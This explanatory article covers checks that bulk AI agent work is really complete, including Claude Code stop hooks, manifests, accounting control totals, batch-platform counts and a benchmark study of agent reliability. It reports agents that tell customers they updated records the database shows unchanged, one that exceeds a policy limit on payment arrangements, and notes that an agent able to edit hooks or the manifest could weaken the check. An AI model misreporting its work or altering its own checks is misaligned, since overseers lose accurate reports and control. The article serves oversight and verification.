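Claude Code's equivalent of a completion gate is a hook, which Anthropic defines as a command or other check that the user writes and Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in a session. The harness runs the hook, so the check doesn't depend on the model to start it. Four of these points matter for bulk work. According to a copy of the hooks reference kept by little-loops, `Stop` fires when Claude finishes responding, `SubagentStop` when a subagent finishes, `TaskCompleted` when a task is about to be marked complete, and `TeammateIdle` when a member of a team of agents is about to go idle. At any of these points, a hook that ends with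 exit code 2 sends Claude back to work.

For a review of the 240 components, the user could save the list of paths before the session. One hook would add a line to a log after every successful call to the tool that reads files. A second hook would run when Claude tries to stop:

```
manifest = paths in components.txt     # saved before the session
opened   = paths in read_log.txt       # written by the first hook
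missing  = manifest - opened

if manifest is empty:
    write "CHECK FAILED" to status.txt and allow the stop
else if missing is not empty and Claude has had fewer than 3 tries:
    block the stop and send Claude the missing paths
else:
    write "CHECKED" and any missing paths to status.txt
    allow the stop
```

Hooks defined in settings files also run inside subagents, and each hook's input identifies the subagent. The log would therefore include files that subagents read, and the main agent wouldn't have to rely on the subagents' own reports of what they read.

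The log can also be inaccurate. If Claude prints 50 files with one shell command, a log of file-reading calls doesn't record any of them, and the hook sends Claude back to files it has already seen. If Claude reads only the first ten lines of a long file, the log counts the whole file as opened. The two lists also need to use the same path format.

Sending Claude back repeatedly could keep a session running forever. Claude Code therefore passes the hook a field, `stop_hook_active`, that is true when Claude is already continuing because of an earlier block, and Anthropic advises checking it. A script that allows the stop whenever this field is true would send Claude back only once. If 25 components were missing and Claude then reviewed ten, the session would end with 15 still unread. The script above instead counts tries and records whatever remains.

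### Checks that fail without blocking

A reconciliation hook can stop working without stopping the agent. These are the results of different outcomes at the `Stop` event, based on the rules that Anthropic sets out:

| Outcome of the hook | Does Claude keep working? |
|---|---|
| It exits with code 2 and lists the missing files | Yes |
| It exits with code 0 and prints nothing | No |
| It crashes and exits with code 1 | No |
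| It can't start because its path is wrong | No |
| It runs past its time limit | No |
| It exits with code 2, but its only output is an error such as "No such file or directory" | No |

The last row can cause problems for hooks that check whether files exist. Suppose a job should produce 240 reports, and the hook looks for each one with a standard shell command. If report 97 is missing, the command prints "No such file or directory". Claude Code treats this as a sign that the hook's own script is missing, and lets the agent stop even though the job is incomplete. A script can avoid this by writing its own message, such as "report 97 has not been created", or by returning a structured decision to block. According to claudefa.st, a script that returns a decision should exit with code 0.

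For other events, users can set a failed hook to block the action. Anthropic excludes the four completion events because Claude can't repair a hook that won't run. That is reasonable, since an agent sent back by a broken check could repeat finished work indefinitely. But when no problem is reported, the user can't tell whether the check passed or broke. The script above therefore writes "CHECKED" to a file when it has worked, and the user should look for a new entry after each run.

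The user also has to keep the agent from changing the check. Claude Code normally picks up changes to hooks in settings files during a session, so an agent with permission to edit those files could weaken the check. An agent that can edit the manifest, `components.txt`, could also remove the paths it skipped. Administrators can put hooks in managed settings, where user or project settings can't disable them. The manifest belongs where the agent has read-only access.

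A hook can also ask a model for a verdict or start a subagent that searches the files, though comparing two lists of paths requires neither. The subagent option is experimental. In Armadillo's example, a subagent verifies that all unit tests pass before Claude stops.

### Task lists and files of remaining work

Claude Code runs hooks when a task is created or completed, so a task list can serve as a manifest. If each component has its own task, a hook can check the log before letting Claude mark that task complete. This catches a skipped component while the work is still in context.

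The check's usefulness depends largely on how finely the list divides the work. A single task called "review all components" triggers the check once, however many components there are. If the agent writes the list, it can leave items off, as the team in the Hacker News thread found when its agent began missing requirements files. A user can compare the tasks with the repository before the work starts, but then might as well save the repository's list directly.

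A file listing the remaining features or components has the same weakness unless something outside the agent controls the entries. The file can help an agent resume after a long session by showing what is left, but it isn't a reliable basis for a completion gate if the agent marks the entries "done".

Users can also have a script run the loop instead of the agent. A script can start Codex with `codex exec` and Claude Code with `claude -p`. Like the harness in the invoice example, it can take one path at a time from the manifest, start a new run for it and save the outcome. This approach doesn't depend on an experimental feature. A successful exit shows only that the run ended normally, so the script needs a separate test of whether the agent did the work.

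### Why passing tests can hide skipped files

Developers usually check code by running tests, often through continuous integration, a service that runs them on every proposed change. Coding products also rely on tests. When OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud service, it gave users terminal logs and test results as evidence of finished work, according to *Your Robot Dev Team*. Later, with its Symphony system, OpenAI began assigning whole tickets to agents and could no longer correct them along the way. Some results were completely wrong, and OpenAI responded partly by having agents run end-to-end tests and try out the application in a browser.

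Tests show whether a program behaves correctly, not whether an agent changed every file. Suppose all 240 components call an old date function, and the company wants to replace it with a new one that gives the same output. The agent converts 228 components and misses 12. The old function still works, so every test passes. The tests would also have passed if the agent had done nothing, because the job wasn't supposed to change the program's behaviour.

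Some checks can find the 12 components:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Existing tests | Pass, because the old function still works |
| Existing tests, after someone deletes the old function | Fail only where a test reaches one of the 12 calls |
| Type checker, after someone deletes the old function | Reports the broken calls in every file it covers |
| Search for the old function's name | Lists the 12 files, and perhaps some comments |
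| Comparison of the manifest with the list of changed files | Lists the 12 files |

Deleting the old function turns any call left unchanged into an error that ordinary tools can detect. A continuous integration rule that rejects any use of the old name also catches these calls, along with any added later. Both methods can miss calls in folders that the tools exclude and code that builds the function's name at runtime.

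New tests may not help much if the agent writes them, because an agent that forgot about 12 components is unlikely to write tests for them. The suite can grow by 228 passing tests without revealing the omission.

These methods can't help with jobs in which the agent only reads files, such as a security review, and they may not be enough for jobs that change only some files. If the job is to correct unclear comments, a file may be unchanged because its comments were already clear or because the agent skipped it. Each item then needs an explicit outcome, even if that outcome is "no change needed".

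### The four jobs in current products

Codex's ordinary subagents and Claude Code's hooks compare the work with a manifest only if someone supplies one. `spawn_agents_on_csv` accounts for every row, but in OpenAI's example the main agent chooses the rows. The table shows who does each job in the set-ups described above.

| Set-up | Who writes the manifest | Who records each item | What makes the comparison | Who sees a mismatch | What the user must do |
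|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, ordinary subagents | The user in the prompt, or the main agent | Subagents report to the main agent | The main agent, if it chooses to | The user, if the final response mentions it | Ask for subagents |
| Codex, `spawn_agents_on_csv` | The main agent in OpenAI's example, or the user | The worker supplies the result and Codex the status | Codex, which marks rows without a report | Anyone who opens the exported file | Ask for the tool, and possibly enable it |
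| Claude Code, no hooks | The user in the prompt, or the agent | The agent, in its own account of the work | The agent, if it chooses to | The user, if the final message mentions it | Nothing |
| Claude Code, hooks as in the example | The user, before the session | A hook, from calls to the file-reading tool | A second hook, when Claude tries to stop | Claude first, then the user in the status file | Write and configure both hooks |
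| Script that starts one run per item | The user's script | The script, from each run's outcome | The script | The user, in the script's output | Write the script |
| Tests in continuous integration | Nobody, unless a test contains a list | The test runner, for each test | The test runner, against expected behaviour | The developer, if a test fails | Write the tests and set up the service |

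## Where enterprise workflow and batch tools put the check

Long before companies had agents, they processed invoices in batches, and some invoices went missing. To detect this, accounting departments totalled each batch before and after processing. The clerk who collected the documents counted them and added up the amounts. A second clerk typed them in, the computer totalled the records it had accepted, and a third person compared the totals. Any difference stayed on an error log until someone explained it.

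### Control totals and separation of duties

Accountants call these figures control totals. A record count is the number of documents, and an amount total is the sum of the monetary amounts on them. A hash total adds up numbers whose sum means nothing in itself, such as invoice numbers, and it usually changes if one document replaces another.

In the running example, the agent posted invoices 208–212 twice and skipped 213–217. The record count is 480 before and after, so it doesn't show the error. A hash total, here the sum of the invoice numbers, does. If the invoices are numbered 1 to 480, the total should be 480 × 481 / 2 = 115,440. The records in the system add up to 115,415, because each duplicated number is five lower than a missing one.

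Errors can cancel out in a hash total too. An agent that skipped invoices 209 and 213 and posted 210 and 212 twice would change neither the count nor the hash total. Comparing the lists by identifier would find all four errors, and on a computer this takes hardly more effort than adding up the numbers.

The old practice also depended on separation of duties, meaning that no one person authorises a transaction, records it, holds the money and reconciles the accounts. An employee who both makes payments and reconciles the bank account could hide a theft or a mistake. Companies enforce the separation partly through access rights, which work equally well for agents. A company can let an agent post invoices but not edit the manifest, the control totals or the error log.

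Other parts of the practice don't carry over as easily. Two copies of the same model can make the same mistakes, whereas a second clerk usually makes different mistakes from the first. A model also doesn't risk losing its job for signing a false reconciliation, as a clerk does. Control totals assume that the number of documents is fixed before the work begins. When an agent finds three invoices in one scanned file, the expected total has to change. In the clerical process, the person who prepared the batch would approve that change, not the person entering it.

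### What current platforms count

Modern tools automate parts of this arrangement. Model providers' batch interfaces accept many separate requests at once and return the results later. Amazon's AWS Step Functions runs workflows whose steps a developer has defined. UiPath sells software robots that operate business applications, and Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents. All four keep records automatically, but they count different things.

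| Platform | What it counts | What makes something a success | Where failures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch interfaces | Requests | The model returned a response | The results that the developer downloads |
| Step Functions | Items in a dataset | The workflow handling the item ended normally | Result files, and an error handler if the company builds one |
| UiPath queues | Queue items | The automation set the status to successful | An automatic retry, or a human reviewer's list |
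| Copilot Studio | Sessions and steps in a plan | The planned steps finished without an error | An activity page and analytics charts |

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer batch interfaces that return each result under an identifier the developer gave the request. Anthropic counts the requests that succeeded, failed, expired or were still waiting when the developer cancelled the batch, and OpenAI counts the total, the completed and the failed. The provider's code produces these counts, so they don't depend on a model's self-report. However, a request can count as successful even if the model refuses the task or its response is cut off at the length limit. The developer's own code also has to post the invoices, so all 480 requests could succeed without any invoice reaching the accounting system. If the developer puts 25 invoices in each request to save money, the interface counts 20 requests,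 and that count stays the same if a response leaves an invoice out.

### Failure thresholds in Step Functions

Step Functions comes closer to counting the invoices themselves. AWS's *Using Map state in Distributed mode for large-scale parallel workloads* describes a feature that reads a dataset, such as a CSV file, and processes its items in separate child workflows, each with its own history. The dataset serves as the manifest. According to AWS's *MapRunItemCounts*, the service counts the items that are pending or running and those that have succeeded, failed, timed out or been aborted, so the counts include an invoice that no workflow has started to process.

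The company can also set how many items may fail before the whole run fails. The default limit is zero, which is strict for a large batch. If each invoice independently has a 1% chance of failing, a batch of 480 has a 99% chance of at least one failure. A 2% limit would allow nine failures, more than the five omissions in the example. At 100%, the run won't fail even if every item does. Someone therefore has to look at the failed items even when the run succeeds, and Step Functions helps by exporting the results in separate files by status.

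A setting that tolerates failures can also prevent an alert. In *How to handle map internal errors in distributed mode*, a question on AWS's user forum, a developer wanted the whole run to fail if any step failed, so that the workflow could send an error email. Steps were failing, but the run didn't register an error. The accepted answer pointed to the failure tolerance setting.

The counts are less exact when a child workflow handles several items. AWS counts items as succeeded or failed by the outcome of the child workflow that processed them. Suppose a child workflow hands 40 invoices to an agent. If the agent skips one and the workflow ends normally, AWS counts 40 successes. If the workflow fails on the last invoice, AWS counts 40 failures, although the agent has already posted 39.

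Retries need care for the same reason. According to AWS, a retry policy set on the whole run applies to all of its child workflows, including those that succeeded. In the invoice job, this could process all 480 invoices again, so each child workflow should first check whether its invoice already has a posting.

### Exceptions in UiPath queues

UiPath's equivalent of a manifest is a queue. UiPath's *Queue Item Statuses* explains that each item has a status showing whether an automation has processed it. An item starts as "New" and becomes "In Progress" when an automation picks it up. A reply in a user forum thread, *How many Orchestrator WorkQueue QueueItem States?*, says that an item left in progress for more than 24 hours becomes "Abandoned".

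UiPath also distinguishes failures that software can retry from those that need a person. Its *Business Exception Vs Application Exception* defines an application exception as a technical problem, such as a program that doesn't respond, and a business exception as data that doesn't meet a business requirement. In UiPath's example, an automation copies employees' phone numbers into a financial application, and one number is incomplete. Retrying won't complete the number, so UiPath suggests notifying a person. If the company has switched on automatic retries, the queue software retries application exceptions, but by default it doesn't retry business exceptions.

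In the invoice job, a missing purchase order number would be a business exception, and a dropped connection would be an application exception.

A company can assign failed items to human reviewers, individually or in bulk. According to UiPath, a reviewer can mark an item as in review, send it back for another attempt, or mark it as verified, which prevents further retries. This is the closest modern equivalent of the accountants' error log, because each exception has a status and someone responsible for it. Each retry creates a new queue item, so a batch of 480 invoices with five retries has 485 queue items, and the company has to compare invoice numbers rather than item counts.

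The queue can show that an invoice was never attempted, but not that one marked successful was handled correctly. The automation sets each item's final status in a step called Set Transaction Status. If the automation contains an agent and that step repeats what the agent reports, a "successful" status is only the agent's own report that it succeeded.

### Activity logs in Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio mainly records what an agent did. Microsoft's *Review agent activity* describes a page that logs each activity in real time, including the agent's decisions, the time it took and any errors. According to Microsoft, Copilot Studio treats a conversation as complete when its planned steps have finished without errors, and as incomplete when a step fails or ends without completing. These rules don't refer to the items within a step, so if the plan has one step for posting all the attached invoices,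 the conversation could count as complete even if five were never posted.

The activity page also explains why the agent acted as it did, but Microsoft warns that this explanation is AI-generated and may be inaccurate. Someone investigating an omission should therefore rely on the logged tool calls.

Microsoft's *Analyze autonomous agents* describes charts that count outcomes by session. For the activity view in Teams, Microsoft defines a session as everything an agent does after a trigger, such as an email, until the session ends. If each of the 480 invoices arrives in its own email and triggers its own session, someone can compare the number of sessions with the mail server's count. If one email has all 480 attached, the log has only one session, and that comparison can't show whether the agent missed an invoice.

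An agent's users and its assigned manager can see its activity. According to Microsoft, a similar view in Microsoft 365 Copilot also shows whether tasks are complete and when an agent needs the user's input. The person who delegated the work can therefore follow its progress, but they would still need a list of invoice numbers to find an omission.

### When the call succeeds but the record is wrong

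All four platforms can record a success without anyone checking the accounting system. Microsoft built ThinkingBox, a test environment for agents, to measure how often such records are wrong.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who asks a support agent for a quiet room. The agent checks the booking and tells the guest that it has added the request, but the booking's special requests field is still empty. To pass this test, an agent has to record the request in the booking and close the support ticket with the correct resolution.

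Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the same records. A second model plays the customer and provides details only when the agent asks for them. The agent can change records only through the tools it has for the task, but it can use them in any order. Afterwards, fixed code compares the final database with the expected one, so the agent fails the test if it makes an unwanted change or misses a required one. For requirements that don't appear in any field, such as telling the guest that the quiet room isn't guaranteed, a judge model answers a narrow yes-or-no question.

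*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used this environment to test 18 models on 507 tasks, running each task 20 times. The tasks came from five fictional businesses: a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Only 30 tasks needed a judge model. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Attempts passed | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all 20 times |
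|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 |

Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once but only 13% every time. Astra solved far fewer tasks at least once but was much more consistent. A company that sees an agent handle one invoice correctly has therefore learned little about how reliably it will handle the next 479. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports that the newer Claude Opus 5.5, which Microsoft tested later, passed 67.2% of attempts and, like Opus 5, passed 241 tasks all 20 times.

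Li, Ko and colleagues also examined whether a failed attempt would have looked successful to someone who saw only the conversation and the tool calls. Of 121,680 attempts by 12 models, 79,853 failed. In 53,697 of those failures (67.24%), the attempt looked complete because the agent ended the conversation normally, had used at least one tool that changes records, and got no explicit error from its last tool call. Even if all 41,827 successful attempts looked complete too, 56% of the attempts that looked complete would have been wrong. The share would probably be lower for the best current models, since these 12 passed only about a third of their attempts.

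Every tool call can succeed and still leave the record wrong. In one case, a car insurance customer asked for more time to pay. The agent looked up her history and found two payment arrangements in the past year, the maximum for her type of account. It granted a third and marked the ticket as solved. No tool returned an error, because the billing software did not enforce the company's limit.

In another case, an employee with read-only access to an application asked for an upgrade, and this time the tool returned an error saying he already had access. The agent told him it had updated his access, but the database contained no new access record. This pattern was more common. On average across the models, 79.9% of failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. Microsoft notes that these categories are based on what appears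 in the log and don't prove the cause.

In the database comparisons, 57.0% of the failed attempts had the wrong number of entries in some collection of records or values, and 77.6% had a wrong value in a field. Many had both problems. A check that only counted entries would therefore have missed 43% of the failures, even if it had been given every correct count in advance.

### How far ThinkingBox applies to bulk work

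ThinkingBox tests single requests, not lists, so its results don't show how often an agent would skip an invoice. Its tasks are also demanding, with company policies of roughly 900 to 3,700 words, and customers would not have noticed some of the failures. In one, a customer asked about a ticket for a missing package, got an accurate answer and confirmed that it had solved the problem. The attempt failed because the agent didn't put the ticket on hold, as company policy required. The companies and records are fictional, although Microsoft based the tasks on confidential support cases.

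The benchmark also doesn't check the agent's final message in 477 of the 507 tasks, so an agent that made the right changes and then described them wrongly would still pass. When Microsoft trained Qwen3.8-27B on similar tasks, rewarding it for correct final records, the number of benchmark tasks it passed all 20 times rose from 38 to 107. Grading the records in training removes the reward for a convincing false claim of completion, but it doesn't reward an honest account of what remains undone.

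Companies also can't copy ThinkingBox's check exactly, because it relies on a correct final database written in advance for every task. A company doesn't have the correct posting for an invoice until someone has processed it, so it can only check the results against rules, such as that each invoice has exactly one posting, the amount matches the invoice and no unrelated record has changed.

### What a company loses when an agent runs the loop

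Suppose a company has a workflow that processes invoices one at a time, and replaces it with a single agent told to post everything in the inbox folder. The agent can handle unfamiliar layouts and odd documents that would have stopped the workflow. But the list of remaining invoices is now in the model's context, and the company loses the status that the workflow recorded for each invoice.

| Event | Workflow that runs once per invoice | One agent that loops over the folder |
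|---|---|---|
| Nobody starts invoice 213 | It stays pending | It leaves no record |
| The application freezes on invoice 90 | That invoice times out and the others continue | The whole run may stall |
| Invoice 41 has no purchase order number | It fails with a reason and goes to a reviewer | The final message may mention it |
| Sixty invoices fail | The run exceeds its threshold and fails | The agent decides whether to report a problem |
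| The run stops halfway | The statuses show what remains | The agent has to work out where it was |

The tool log may still contain most of this information, but someone has to reconstruct it, because one command can post any number of invoices. The separation of duties disappears too, because the agent now keeps the list, does the work and reports the result.

The company can avoid most of these losses by keeping the workflow and running the agent inside it on one invoice at a time. As in the harness loop described earlier, fixed code then queries the accounting system, this time for both the invoice number and the amount, and sets the item's status from the result. If the posting were missing, the child workflow in Step Functions would fail. In UiPath, the automation would mark the item as an exception, which could then go to a reviewer.

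That query matters because two-thirds of the failures in the ThinkingBox analysis ended normally, without an error from the last tool call. A workflow that checked only whether the agent ended without an error would have counted them as successes. The query needs an independent figure for the amount. If the agent misreads €1,250 as €12,500 and supplies that figure for both the posting and the check, the check will pass.
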